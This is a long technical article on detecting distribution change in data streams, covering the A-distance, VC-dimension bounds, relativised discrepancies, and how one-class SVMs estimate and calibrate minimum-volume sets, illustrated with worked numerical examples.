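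For n possible values, the number of points required grows at least as fast as n^(2/3). Kifer and colleagues cited the original version of this result, from 2000. Batu and colleagues later acknowledged gaps in its proof, but Valiant had by then given a correct one. A continuous measurement has infinitely many possible values, and Diakonikolas, Kane and Liu (2023) point out in *Testing Closeness of Multivariate Distributions via Ramsey Theory* that no finite sample is enough for arbitrary continuous distributions, even in one dimension.

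Distances that add up squared differences have the opposite fault and can be small even when two distributions are very different. The Euclidean distance is only 0.014 between two distributions that are each uniform on 10,000 values, with no values in common.

### The A-distance

Kifer and colleagues solved this by letting the user choose a family 𝒜 of sets that matter. The A-distance between distributions P and Q is

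d(P, Q) = 2 sup |P(A) − Q(A)|, over all sets A in the family 𝒜,

where sup means the largest value, or the value that the differences approach if none is largest. To estimate it from two windows, the algorithm replaces the probability of each set with the share of a window's points that fall in it.

For a single measurement such as brightness, the natural family is all intervals. Someone monitoring pollution on a map might choose rectangles or circles. With intervals, the distribution that avoids a 5 in the ninth decimal place is only two billionths away from the original.

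If the family contains only the initial segments, each consisting of everything below some value x, the A-distance is twice the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which statisticians already used to compare two samples. A family of intervals can give a larger distance for the same change. Suppose brightness follows a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 5, and then starts to alternate between 40 and 60. The probability of an initial segment changes by at most 0.48, so the distance is 0.95. The probability of the interval between 40 and 60 falls from 0.95 to zero, so the distance with intervals is 1.91.

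The interval also describes the change, so the operator can see that 95% of images used to have a brightness between 40 and 60 and that none do now. Kifer and colleagues suggest that this kind of description could save a user from rebuilding a whole model when only one region of the data has changed.

*Optimal Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Testing Closeness of Structured Distributions* (2015) gives a test that measures the distance between two distributions over unions of up to k intervals, using as few samples as possible. A larger k gives a richer family of sets, which lets the test detect finer changes. Under mild assumptions, the distance approaches total variation as k grows. Diakonikolas and colleagues have since extended the idea to rectangles in many dimensions.

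### Counting the groups that intervals can pick out

Using a restricted family of sets makes it possible to estimate the distance, because each window contains only finitely many points and two intervals that contain the same points from both windows give the same result. How well the distance can be estimated therefore depends on how many different groups of points the family can pick out.

Intervals can pick out seven of the eight possible subsets of three points on a line, all except the two outer points without the middle one. For n points, they can pick out n(n + 1)/2 + 1 subsets, including the empty one, which is 80,201 for 400 points. Arbitrary sets can pick out all 2⁴⁰⁰ subsets of 400 points, a number with 121 digits.

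The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the largest number of points from which a family of sets can pick out every possible group. It is named after the two researchers who worked on generalised portraits in the 1960s. The dimension is 2 for intervals, 1 for initial segments and infinite for the family of all sets. If it is a finite number d, the number of groups the family can pick out from n points grows at most roughly as n^d, instead of doubling with every point.

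To see why this helps, suppose that nothing has changed. Each point in one window is paired with a point in the other, and a coin toss decides whether to swap them. The swapped windows are exactly as likely as the original ones. For any fixed group of points, the difference between the windows' shares is therefore a sum of terms with random signs, which is rarely far from zero. With 1,600 points in each window, the chance that the shares differ by 0.2 or more is below 3 in 10¹⁴.

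Intervals can pick out about 5.1 million different groups from the 3,200 points in the two windows. The chance that any of these groups contains shares of the two windows that differ by 0.2 is at most the sum of the chances for each group, which is below 1 in 7 million. If arbitrary sets are allowed, the sum has 2³²⁰⁰ terms and gives no useful limit.

The bound that Kifer and colleagues state also covers the case where the distributions differ. For windows S₁ and S₂ of m points each, the probability that some set A in the family has

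| |P₁(A) − P₂(A)| − |S₁(A) − S₂(A)| | ≥ ε

is less than 4Π(2m)e^(−mε²/4), where Π(2m) is the largest number of groups that the family can pick out from 2m points. It limits false alarms and missed changes at once, because the measured difference is close to the true one for every set in the family. They then give the same bound for an error of ε in the A-distance itself. That step overlooks the factor of 2 in the definition, and the exponent should be −mε²/16.

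### Giving rare regions more weight

The A-distance is the same for a rise from 0 to 3% in the share of points falling in a region as for a rise from 50% to 53%. With 1,000 points in each window, a difference as large as the second arises by chance about 18% of the time. The first rise, from no points to 30, almost never happens by chance.

The reason is that the share of a sample that falls in a region of probability p varies by chance in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), which is close to √p when p is small. Kifer and colleagues therefore divide each difference by a quantity of this kind. Let a be the average of P(A) and Q(A). Their two relativised discrepancies are

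φ(P, Q) = sup |P(A) − Q(A)| / √min(a, 1 − a)

and

Ξ(P, Q) = sup |P(A) − Q(A)| / √(a(1 − a)).

For the rise from 0 to 0.03, a is 0.015 and the ratio in φ is 0.03/√0.015, or 0.245. For the rise from 0.50 to 0.53, a is 0.515, so the smaller of a and 1 − a is 0.485, and the ratio is 0.043. The corresponding ratios in Ξ are 0.247 and 0.060. The two measures nearly agree on rare regions, but Ξ gives somewhat more weight to regions with a probability near one half.

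### How many points a new region needs

Suppose that no point in the reference window falls in some interval, while a share η (eta) of the current window does. According to Kifer and colleagues, 30/η points in each window should be enough to be 99% sure with φ that the distribution has changed, while the bound for the plain A-distance requires on the order of 1/η² points.

The first figure is too low by their own theorem. If nothing has changed, and each window has n points, the theorem states that φ exceeds ε with probability at most

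(2n)^d e^(−nε²/4).

For intervals, d is 2, and a new region of weight η gives φ = √(2η), so the bound becomes 4n²e^(−nη/2). At the proposed n = 30/η, the exponential is always e⁻¹⁵, or about 3 in 10 million, but the factor 4n² grows as η shrinks. For η = 0.1, n is 300 and the bound is 11% instead of 1%. For η = 0.01, n is 3,000 and the bound is 11, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

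Setting the bound to 1% gives about 355 points for η = 0.1 and 4,570 for η = 0.01. The formula 30/η lacks a factor that grows with the logarithm of 1/η. φ still has a large advantage, because the bound for the plain difference in shares requires about 10,350 points for η = 0.1 and 1.43 million for η = 0.01.

The operator can use these numbers only to decide when to trust a difference that has appeared. Guaranteeing that the test will catch a real change takes more data. Kifer and colleagues prove that φ obeys the triangle inequality, so the φ between the two windows can differ from the φ between the true distributions by at most the sum of the two windows' sampling errors. (They only conjecture that Ξ obeys the inequality, but Ξ always lies between φ and 2φ, so similar guarantees follow.) Suppose an interval's probability rises from 0 to 0.1, and the operator wants at most a 1% chance of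 a false alarm and a 1% chance of missing the change. The best threshold for φ is then about 0.148, and each window needs about 4,160 points.

The limit on sampling errors comes from a 1993 inequality by Anthony and Shawe-Taylor, which Kifer and colleagues quote without its leading factor of 4. In *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions*, Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri (2013) found that the inequality's proof and several others relied on a fact that nobody in machine learning had proved. The fact is that if each of m trials succeeds with probability above 1/m, the number of successes reaches its mean with probability above 1/4. Greenberg and Mohri then proved it. The newest version of the inequality, in Portier's *A uniform relative deviation inequality for VC-subgraph classes* (2026), does not need that fact and lowers the factor from 4 to 3/2.

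For an operator these corrections hardly matter. Putting the 4 back raises the 4,160 points to about 4,340.

### Why false alarms are certain in the end

All these bounds apply to a single comparison of two windows. A monitor makes a new comparison whenever a point arrives, and each comparison is another chance for a false alarm.

Kifer and colleagues use an example with two coins to show that no threshold can rule out false alarms. One coin is fair and the other always lands heads. An adversary flips a coin at each step, reports the result, and may secretly switch coins at any time. Suppose a detector remembers the last 20 flips and raises an alarm if all are heads. Even if the adversary uses only the fair coin, 20 heads in a row will eventually come up, after about 2.1 million flips on average. Remembering one more flip roughly doubles the average wait, but a false alarm is still certain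 to happen.

The argument applies to any detector that has a fixed amount of memory and can raise an alarm, because every pattern that fits in its memory eventually appears. A detector that counted the flips could require stronger evidence as time went on, and researchers have since used this idea to build tests that stay valid at every moment.

Kifer and colleagues instead limited the rate of false alarms. In a size(n, p) test, the probability of an alarm within the first n points is at most p when nothing changes. A size(50,000, 0.05) test, for example, has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in the first 50,000 points. A stream many times longer will probably contain some false alarms.

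### One threshold for every data source

To build such a test, the operator needs to know how large the distance between the windows gets by chance over n points. For a single continuous measurement, such as mammogram brightness, this doesn't depend on how the data are distributed, so the operator doesn't have to know the distribution beforehand.

The Wilcoxon, Kolmogorov-Smirnov, φ and Ξ statistics depend only on the order of the readings from lowest to highest. Stretching or squeezing the brightness scale preserves this order, so intervals can still pick out the same groups of readings. If the readings are independent and come from one continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and every order is equally likely, whatever the distribution is.

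If the reference window and the current window each contain two readings, the four readings can come in 24 orders. In eight of them, both readings from one window lie below both readings from the other, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is 1. In the other 16 it is 0.5. When the readings are independent and the distribution has not changed, all 24 orders are equally likely, so the statistic is 1 with probability one third. This holds for any continuous measurement, such as brightness or blood pressure.

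The same reasoning covers the whole stream. Let F be the largest distance that the algorithm finds as the current window slides over the first n points. The probability that F exceeds a value c is the fraction of all orders of n points in which F is greater than c. Listing every order is impractical, because even 20 points have more than 2 × 10¹⁸ of them. Kifer and colleagues instead simulate streams of random numbers, compute F for each, and set the threshold α so that F exceeds it in only a fraction p of the simulated streams. They do this once for each pair of window sizes, and can then reuse the threshold on any stream.

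The number of simulated streams limits how precisely the threshold can be set. With 500 streams and a target of 5%, the threshold's actual false alarm probability will usually be between 3% and 7%. Getting it between 4% and 6% with 95% confidence takes about 1,800 streams.

Counts and other discrete data have ties, so the exact result no longer holds. Kifer and colleagues prove that, for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov, φ and Ξ statistics, a threshold for continuous data causes no more false alarms on discrete data than intended, although it may miss more changes. This is because if one breaks the ties arbitrarily, intervals can still pick out every group they could before, and perhaps others, so the distance can only stay the same or grow. The proof doesn't cover the Wilcoxon test.

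### Updating the distance with a tree

Re-sorting thousands of points each time a new one arrives would be slow. Kifer and colleagues found a way to update the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic by recomputing only a few numbers.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic can be computed from one sorted list of both windows' points, in which each reference point has weight −1/m₁ and each current point has weight 1/m₂. The running sum of the weights, from left to right, is the current window's share of points up to that place minus the reference window's share. The statistic is the largest absolute value of this sum. For intervals, the largest difference in shares is the highest running sum minus the lowest.

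Suppose the reference window contains 48 and 52, and the current window contains 40 and 60. The sorted list is 40, 48, 52, 60, with weights ½, −½, −½ and ½. The running sums are ½, 0, −½ and 0, so the statistic is ½ for initial segments. For intervals it is ½ − (−½) = 1, because the interval from 48 to 52 contains both reference values and no current values.

The algorithm stores the list as the leaves of a balanced binary tree. Each node keeps the total weight, the highest running sum and the lowest running sum for the block of points beneath it. A parent node computes these values from those of its two children. Its highest running sum is the left child's highest, or the left child's total plus the right child's highest, whichever is greater. In the example, the left block (40, 48) has total 0, highest ½ and lowest 0. The right block (52, 60) has total 0, highest 0 and lowest −½. Combining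 them gives a highest of ½ and a lowest of −½, as before.

Each new point adds one leaf to the tree and removes another. Only the nodes on the paths from those two leaves to the root need updating. With two windows of 1,600 points each, this means updating about 12 nodes per leaf instead of processing all 3,200 points, and the work grows only with the logarithm of the window size.

No such shortcut was known for φ and Ξ. Computing them takes time proportional to the number of points in the windows for initial segments, and to the square of that number for intervals, which here means about 10 million steps for each new point.

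### Two million simulated points

Kifer and colleagues tested the method on artificial streams because they could not know when the distribution had changed in real ones. Each stream had 2,000,000 points, and the distribution changed every 20,000, for a total of 99 changes. At each change they added a random amount, up to a fixed limit in either direction, to every parameter of the distribution. They ran four pairs of windows, with sizes of 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 points per window. They counted an alarm as on time if the change was still in the current window or had left it no more than one window length earlier.

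They compared the Wilcoxon test, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic (KS) over initial segments and over intervals, and φ and Ξ over initial segments. The table gives the results for thresholds of size(50,000, 0.05), the stricter of two settings. The first number is how many alarms were on time, and the second is how many were late or false. The bottom row gives the average number of false alarms on five control streams in which nothing changed.

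| Stream | Wilcoxon | KS | KS, intervals | φ | Ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, changing width | 0 / 4 | 25 / 15 | 52 / 27 | 86 / 13 | 85 / 9 |
| 90% normal, 10% uniform | 0 / 0 | 0 / 7 | 2 / 9 | 12 / 27 | 12 / 18 |
| 10% normal, 90% uniform | 0 / 4 | 3 / 14 | 9 / 24 | 2 / 9 | 5 / 9 |
| Normal | 6 / 16 | 9 / 27 | 10 / 26 | 11 / 31 | 16 / 22 |
| Exponential | 6 / 34 | 9 / 26 | 4 / 14 | 5 / 18 | 4 / 20 |
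| Binomial (discrete) | 25 / 30 | 20 / 26 | 13 / 15 | 11 / 18 | 15 / 23 |
| Poisson (discrete) | 31 / 26 | 16 / 27 | 10 / 18 | 9 / 17 | 17 / 11 |
| No change | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

The statistics φ and Ξ seem best suited to the uniform stream. It starts with points spread evenly between −5 and 5, and each change widens or narrows the range. If the range grows to ±5.5, about 4.5% of points fall below −5, where none fell before. That is about 73 points in a window of 1,600, and it gives a φ of 0.30, about 8.5 times its chance variation for such a region. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is only 0.045, below the 0.048 or so that even a single comparison at the 5% level would require. The Wilcoxon test can't detect the change because the range widens equally on both sides.

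Some of the 99 alarms that φ raised on this stream at the stricter setting may have been false, with as many changes missed. Kifer and colleagues concluded from the count that φ very probably detected all 99 changes. At the looser setting, size(20,000, 0.05), however, it raised 112 alarms, so at least 13 were false or repeated, although the control streams had only 3.6 false alarms each. A likely cause is that the algorithm had to replace its reference window more often on this stream. False alarms often come from an unrepresentative reference window, and tend to come soon after the algorithm has filled it. On a control stream, the algorithm can keep one good window for a very long time, whereas a stream that changes every 20,000 points keeps forcing it to take a new one.

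Every method did badly on the normal stream, detecting at most 16 of the 99 changes on time. The changes were small. The mean moved by 0.3 on average, against a standard deviation of 5, while chance alone makes the difference between the means of two 1,600-point windows vary by 0.18. The standard deviation changed by similar amounts. Kifer and colleagues write that the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test did better overall on the normal and exponential streams, but their results support this only for alarms on time in the exponential stream. On the normal stream, Ξ had the most alarms on time and φ had the most alarms in total.

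In the two mixtures, which test works best depends on where the change occurs. When the stream is mostly normal with a little uniform noise, a change in the proportions shows up mainly in the thin tails, and φ and Ξ perform best. The reverse mixture, which appears only in a longer version of the paper, is nearly flat with a small bulge in the middle. There, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test over intervals did better than the ordinary version, which Kifer and colleagues had expected to be favoured. A bulge that grows evenly around the middle leaves half the points on either side, so the share of points in an initial segment ending at the middle stays the same, while the share in an interval around the bulge changes.

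The order reversed on the discrete streams. For the Poisson stream, the Wilcoxon test raised 31 alarms on time and φ raised 9. Changing the Poisson parameter shifts most of the distribution in one direction, which is the kind of change the Wilcoxon test is designed to detect. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the thresholds for the other statistics are conservative on discrete data and the Wilcoxon test's false alarm rate there was unknown. Still, the remark by Kifer and colleagues that φ and Ξ do "not perform much worse" than the others is too favorable to φ. The table better supports their more modest conclusion that no test is best in all situations.

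In *Detecting Changes in Data Streams*, a set of seminar slides on the paper, Charlin (2005) asked which statistic to use in practice and whether the statistics could be combined. One can run several at once, but each adds its own false alarms, so every threshold would have to be stricter. Charlin also asked why one shouldn't simply compare means, since the mean of a window with hundreds of points is close to normally distributed. Comparing means would work for the Poisson stream but fail on the uniform stream, where the mean stays at zero through all 99 changes.

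### Independent points and a single measurement

Kifer and colleagues would like to relax the assumption that the points are independent. Charlin noted that this assumption is hard to drop because much of the theory depends on it. The simulated thresholds require every order of the points to be equally likely. Repeated images of the same woman make some orders more likely than others, so the limit on false alarms no longer holds.

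The other restriction is that the method handles only one measurement. The bounds based on VC dimension also hold for rectangles in several dimensions, but the simulated thresholds and the tree both require points that can be sorted along a line. Monitoring each measurement separately can miss a change in how the measurements relate. If brightness and contrast used to rise together and now move in opposite directions, each may still have exactly the distribution it had before. Kifer and colleagues left open which families of sets to use in higher dimensions and how to search them quickly. Dasu, Krishnan and colleagues used a different distance, relative entropy, for such data in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Detecting Changes in Multi-Dimensional Data Streams*.

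## 2005 to 2015: what the one-class boundary estimates and how to set it

Kifer and colleagues let the user choose which sets of points matter. A user of the one-class SVM implicitly makes a similar choice by picking a kernel. In 1999 Schölkopf and colleagues had a working algorithm, but no proof that it finds any particular region and no rule for choosing the kernel's width. Researchers worked on both problems over the following years.

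### The smallest region that holds 95% of the data

The ideal target is the minimum-volume set, the smallest region G that holds at least a given share q of the probability:

minimise volume(G) subject to P(G) ≥ q.

A minimum-volume set has the smallest volume of any region that holds the same probability, so it lies where the density is high. Volume means length for one measurement and area for two. Every density level set, which contains all the points where the density is at least some level τ, is a minimum-volume set. Swapping a piece of the level set for an outside piece with the same probability increases the volume, because the density is at least τ in the piece removed and below τ in the piece added.

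The converse can fail where the density is flat. In the earlier example of evenly spread brightness, the ranges 40 to 59 and 41 to 60 are equally short, so there is no single smallest region. In *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, Scott and Nowak (2006) nevertheless prefer to specify the share q rather than the level τ. If an operator rescales brightness from 0–100 to 0–1, every density value grows by a factor of 100 and τ must change, but the smallest region still contains the same images.

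A small region limits missed novelties, as Root, Saligrama and Qian (2018) argue in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets and Anomaly Detectors from KNN Graphs*. If the density of the novelties is nowhere above C, the chance that a novelty falls inside the region is at most C times the region's volume. For example, if stray images have a brightness spread evenly between 0 and 100, a region of length 20 accepts 20% of them and a region of length 40 accepts 40%, even if normal images fall outside both equally often. For evenly spread novelties, the minimum-volume set misses the fewest of any rule with the same false alarm rate. If the stray images instead all have a brightness near 50 and the set includes those values, it misses all of them.

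False alarms are easy to control on their own. A detector that ignores the image and rejects 5% of inputs at random has a 5% false alarm rate, but it misses 95% of novelties. The setting ν caps the fraction of training points outside the boundary but doesn't limit misses. El-Yaniv and Nisenson (2010), in *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification*, note that controlling false alarms this way doesn't show that a one-class SVM finds the smallest region. They also treat detection as a game in which the novelties are chosen by an adversary, such as an intruder, who has no reason to spread attacks evenly.

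### Classifying real data against artificial data

In *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) turned the search for a density level set into ordinary two-class classification. The user picks a reference distribution, for example one spread evenly over all possible readings. A point x counts as anomalous if h(x), the density of the normal data divided by the density of the reference, is at most a threshold τ.

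The user labels the real data +1, draws artificial points from the reference, and labels those −1. If the real data get a total weight of 1/(1 + τ) and the artificial data get τ/(1 + τ), the probability that a point at x is real is

h(x) / (h(x) + τ).

This exceeds one half exactly when h(x) > τ, so the best possible classifier draws its boundary around the level set.

Suppose brightness is Gaussian with mean 50 and standard deviation 5, the reference distribution is uniform from 0 to 100, and τ = 1. An image at 55 has h = 4.84, so the probability that it is real is 0.83. At 65, h is 0.089 and the probability is 0.08. An image is equally likely to be real or from the reference at 39.8 and 60.2. The region between these values covers 20.4% of the scale and excludes 4.2% of normal images.

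The great advantage is that an operator can now measure how good a detector is without any real novelties. The weighted error is

(1/(1 + τ)) × (share of normal data rejected) + (τ/(1 + τ)) × (share of reference data accepted),

and held-out data give an estimate of both shares. Steinwart and colleagues prove that a sequence of detectors approaches the lowest possible error if and only if its regions approach the true level set, in the sense that the reference probability of the points on which they disagree goes to zero. The proof assumes that the normal data have a density relative to the reference, and that h equals τ only on a set of reference probability zero. They also prove that a two-class support vector machine trained in this way reaches the lowest error as data accumulate. For that result the inputs must lie in a compact space, the kernel must be rich enough to approximate any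 continuous function (the Gaussian is), and the penalty on complexity must shrink to zero, but not too quickly.

They then used the weighted error to choose the settings of four detectors and to compare them. On ten-dimensional artificial data that were roughly Gaussian, fitting a Gaussian worked best, and the one-class SVM was clearly the worst at the low values of τ that are useful for rare anomalies. Its disadvantage grew when the data had two clusters. On 16 months of network traffic from one computer, their own method and a mixture of Gaussians did much better than the one-class SVM at nearly every level. They acknowledge that this comparison may be unfair to the one-class SVM, because they scored it using a reference distribution that it makes no use of. But Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott also found two-class machines more reliable than one-class machines in *Learning Minimum Volume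 Sets with Support Vector Machines* (2006).

### A density with its top cut off

Whether the one-class SVM itself finds a level set was still an open question. Vert and Vert (2006) answered it in *Consistency and Convergence Rates of One-Class SVMs and Related Algorithms*. They write the problem in an equivalent form, as the search for a function g that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − g(xᵢ)) + λ‖g‖²,

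where n is the number of training points. Here g is the usual score divided by the threshold, so the ordinary boundary lies at g = 1, and the number λ plays the part of ν.

They keep λ fixed and let the width of the Gaussian kernel shrink as data accumulate. The training points must be independent, and their density p(x) must be bounded and zero outside a bounded region. With n training points of d measurements each, the width must go to zero more slowly than n^(−1/d), so that each point still has many others within a kernel width. The fitted function g then converges to p(x)/(2λ), capped at 1 where p(x) exceeds 2λ. If 2λ is 0.04, for instance, g tends to 1 at brightnesses where the density is 0.08 or 0.05, and to 0.25 where it is 0.01.

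An operator who wants the region where the density is at least 0.01 can therefore take the points where g is at least 0.25. Vert and Vert prove that this works for any level τ strictly below 2λ, provided that 2λ is below the peak of the density. They score a region by its probability minus τ times its volume, which the true level set maximises, and show that the fitted region's score converges to that maximum.

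The theorem doesn't cover the one-class SVM's default boundary, which lies at g = 1. Throughout the dense part of the data, g tends to 1, so tiny errors determine which side of the boundary a point there falls on. This is a second reason for Schölkopf and colleagues' advice to loosen the threshold on new data.

Convergence can also be very slow. Even in the smoothest case analysed, halving the bound on the error of the quantity being minimised takes about 11 times as much data when each data point has one measurement, and about 130,000 times as much when each has ten.

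### Searching for the smallest region directly

Scott and Nowak's kernel-free method takes a family of candidate sets, such as all intervals or all unions of grid cells, and picks the smallest one that contains at least a share q − t of the training points. They choose the tolerance t so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of training points in every set in the family is within t of that set's true probability.

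The family's best set has a true probability of at least q, so it contains at least a share q − t of the training points. That makes it one of the candidates, so the chosen set is no larger than the best one. The chosen set also contains at least a share q − t of the training points, so its true probability is at least q − 2t. These bounds on the region's size and false alarm rate hold for any distribution and a finite number of points.

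The tolerance t is large unless there is a lot of data. For intervals and δ = 0.05, the formula gives t = 0.78 with 1,000 points, which is too large to be useful. With a million points, t falls to 0.03, and a target of 95% guarantees 88.5%. If the family grows at a suitable rate as data accumulate, the volume and probability of the chosen set converge to their ideal values for every distribution. But grids soon become unmanageable as the number of measurements grows. With ten bins per measurement, two measurements give 100 cells and ten give ten billion.

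### One data set, three kernel widths

The convergence results require a width that shrinks at the right rate, but they don't specify which width to use for a particular data set. We can return to the three training points 0, 1 and 4, with ν = ½ and the kernel exp(−(x − y)²/c).

With c = 0.01, no point resembles any other. Each gets a weight of 1/3, the threshold is 1/3, and the rule accepts the three training points and practically nothing else. With c = 1, as before, the rule accepts the interval from 0 to 1 and a narrow interval around 4. With c = 100, all three points look alike. The points 0 and 4 get a weight of ½ each, the threshold is 0.926, and the rule accepts everything from 0 to 4, including the empty stretch between 1 and 4.

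All three fits keep every training point inside the boundary, so they all satisfy the cap set by ν. But the first would reject nearly every new normal point, and the last would accept a novelty at 2.5. ν and the number of training points outside the boundary are therefore not enough to determine the right width.

### Choosing the width and the threshold on held-out data

One way to choose the kernel width is to try many values and keep the one with the lowest weighted error on held-out normal data and artificial points, as Steinwart and colleagues did. Tax and Duin had already proposed using evenly spread artificial points to choose the settings of their own method.

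Another way is to compare volumes using the mass volume curve, which Clémençon and Thomas (2017) describe in *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking*. Lowering the threshold on a score enlarges the accepted region, and the curve plots the region's volume against the probability it contains. A lower curve is better, and no score has a lower curve than the density itself.

In *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation* (2015), Thomas, Feuillard and Gramfort combine such a curve with a threshold set on held-out data. They observe that setting ν = 0.05 to obtain a region that holds 95% of the data can work badly, whatever the kernel width, so they set ν to 0.4. The larger ν puts the 95% boundary where the score follows the density, well away from the flat top that Vert and Vert found.

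Their procedure fits a one-class SVM to a random 80% of the data for each candidate width. It uses the other 20% to find the thresholds that accept ten shares of those points, from 91% to 99%. It estimates the volume of each resulting region by scattering 10,000 random points over a box around the data and counting how many land in the region. It then keeps the width with the smallest area under the curve of volume against share, and uses the threshold that accepts 95% of the points at that width. Because the split is random, the procedure repeats it several times and averages the fitted functions.

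Thomas and colleagues tested this on 1,000 points from two round clusters in the plane, where they could calculate the true minimum-volume set. Their method's region differed less from the true set than the standard method's did over a wide range of widths, even though they had used the true set to choose the standard method's width. Their method was also more accurate across sample sizes when its own procedure set the width. In a test with 500 points, it did about as well as thresholding a density estimate in two and three dimensions, and better in four to eight. On two measurements from 506 Boston suburbs, the regions meant to hold 90% and 95% of the points held 91% and 95%, although these figures include the points used for fitting.

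The evidence is good for data with few dimensions, most of it artificial. The method doesn't work with many more dimensions, because it estimates a volume by scattering points, and too few of them land inside. A ball that just fits inside a box fills 0.25% of it in ten dimensions, so about 25 of the 10,000 points land in the ball. In twenty dimensions, the expected number is 0.0002. Thomas and colleagues put the practical limit at about ten dimensions, far fewer than the number of pixels in a mammogram.

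Setting the threshold has no such limit, because it requires only the scores of held-out normal data. Suppose an operator has 199 held-out images and sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. If a new normal image comes independently from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking, so it falls below the threshold with probability 10/200, or 5%. The 5% is an average over possible held-out sets. With one set of 199 images, the false alarm rate could easily be 3.5% or 6.5%. With 2,000 images, it would usually be within half a percentage point of 5%.

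The calculation also requires that the operator has not already used those images to choose the width. Thomas and colleagues use the same 20% for both purposes, and picking the width with the smallest volumes favours thresholds that happen to be too tight. A third set of images would avoid this, but holding out more normal data does not help a badly shaped region catch more novelties.

Root and colleagues use distances between points instead of volumes. For each training point, their method computes the distance to its Kth nearest neighbour. It does the same for a new point and flags it if fewer than 5% of the training points have a distance at least as large. They prove that the accepted region converges to the minimum-volume set if the density is smooth and K grows suitably with the amount of data. The user must choose K instead of a kernel width.

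### "Smallest" in which coordinates?

All this assumes that volume is the right measure of size, but volume depends on how the operator records the data. For example, if a reading x between 0 and 1 has density 2x, low readings are rare, and the smallest region that holds 95% of the readings runs from 0.224 to 1. A reading of 0.1 falls outside it and counts as an outlier. If the operator records y = x⁴ instead, the density of y is 1/(2√y), which is highest near zero. The smallest region that holds 95% then consists of the readings with x below 0.975, and the reading of 0.1 is among the most typical.

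The readings themselves have not changed. Any single continuous measurement can be expressed on a scale where the data are spread evenly, and on that scale no reading is more typical than another.

The reply of Schölkopf and colleagues was that the kernel fixes what "small" means, because their method measures size in the feature space and not by volume. De Vito, Rosasco and Toigo (2012) develop the same idea in *Learning Sets with Separating Kernels*, where the kernel defines the distance between two points as

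√(k(x, x) + k(y, y) − 2k(x, y)).

For the earlier images, described by brightness and contrast, setting c = 2 gives a distance of 0.89 between (1, 1) and (1, 2) and 1.41 between (1, 1) and (5, 1). No two images can be further apart than that.

If the operator switches from x to y but still calculates each similarity from the original x, the one-class SVM gives the same decisions as before. In practice, however, people apply a Gaussian kernel to whatever numbers they have recorded, and a Gaussian kernel on y is a different kernel from one on x, so the decisions can change. By the consistency theorem, the score converges to the ordinary density as the kernel width shrinks, and that density also depends on the coordinates.

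Steinwart and colleagues deal with the objection more openly by using a reference distribution. If the operator converts the reference to the new scale along with the data, the ratio h(x) stays the same. In the example, a reference spread evenly over x gives h = 2x on either scale, so a reading of 0.1 is unusual on both.

The operator still has to pick the reference, which amounts to guessing what novelties look like. If the reference is the true distribution of faults and τ matches how common they are, the level set is also the best rule for separating faults from normal data. If the guess is wrong, a detector can find the level set perfectly and still miss most faults. Steinwart and colleagues therefore warn against judging novelty detectors by their error on labelled faults, because that error depends partly on how well the reference matches the faults in the test.

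## 2000 to 2026: one-class models used to monitor a stream

If an operator sets the threshold of a one-class SVM on held-out data, the model flags a known share of normal inputs. Suppose this share is 5%, and one week the model flags 10% of a hospital's images. No single flag proves that the images have changed, because the model always flags a few normal ones, but the doubled rate suggests that they have. Researchers have used this idea to detect change with models that were built to flag single points.

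### Counting flags

Let A be the region outside a fitted boundary, P the distribution of normal data and P′ the current distribution. The flag rate is the share of points that fall in A. On held-out normal data it estimates P(A), and in the current window it estimates P′(A). Comparing the two rates measures

2|P(A) − P′(A)|,

which is the A-distance of Kifer and colleagues for a family with only one set in it. The one-class SVM learns this set from normal data.

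The test needs only the binomial distribution. Suppose the held-out flag rate is 5% and the window holds 200 images. If nothing has changed and the images are independent, the expected number of flags is 10, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or 3.1. A count of 20 flags is 3.2 standard deviations above the expected number, and chance alone produces 20 or more in about one window in 375. An operator who raises an alarm at 16 or more flags gets a false alarm in 4.4% of windows and detects a doubling of the true flag rate about 86% of the time.

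Testing a single set takes less data than testing many. Intervals can pick out 80,201 groups from two windows of 200 points. If the operator keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5% by adding up the chances for all these groups, the difference in at least one group must reach about five standard deviations to raise an alarm. With a single set, two standard deviations are enough. The flag count also works for inputs with any number of measurements, because the model reduces each input to a yes or a no.

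The operator needs to know the normal flag rate accurately. A threshold set on 199 held-out images to flag 5% of normal images could easily flag 6.5%. An alarm triggered by 16 flags in a window would then be false in 23% of windows instead of 4.4%.

### Changes inside the boundary

The flag count can't detect a change that leaves P(A) the same. In the earlier example of the screening van, the split between brighter and darker images went from 50:50 to 80:20. If 5% of each group's images fall outside the boundary, the flag rate stays at 5%, and the count won't reveal the change however many images are collected.

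A more extreme case is a faulty scanner that sends the same ordinary image over and over. The image lies inside the boundary, so the model flags none of the copies, and an operator who looks only for too many flags will never get an alarm. The total variation distance between the old and new streams is 2, the largest possible value, but the A-distance for the single set A is only 2 × 0.05 = 0.1.

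Checking for too few flags helps if the window is large. With 200 images, a window has no flags by chance about once in 28,500 windows. With 50 images, this happens 8% of the time, so the operator can learn very little from a window without flags.

The operator can also compare the scores themselves, for example with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which in effect tries every possible threshold at once. The test would detect the fault because the repeated image always gets the same score. It would still miss a change that moves images between two places with equal scores, such as the two sides of a symmetrical cluster.

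### Jet engines on a test stand

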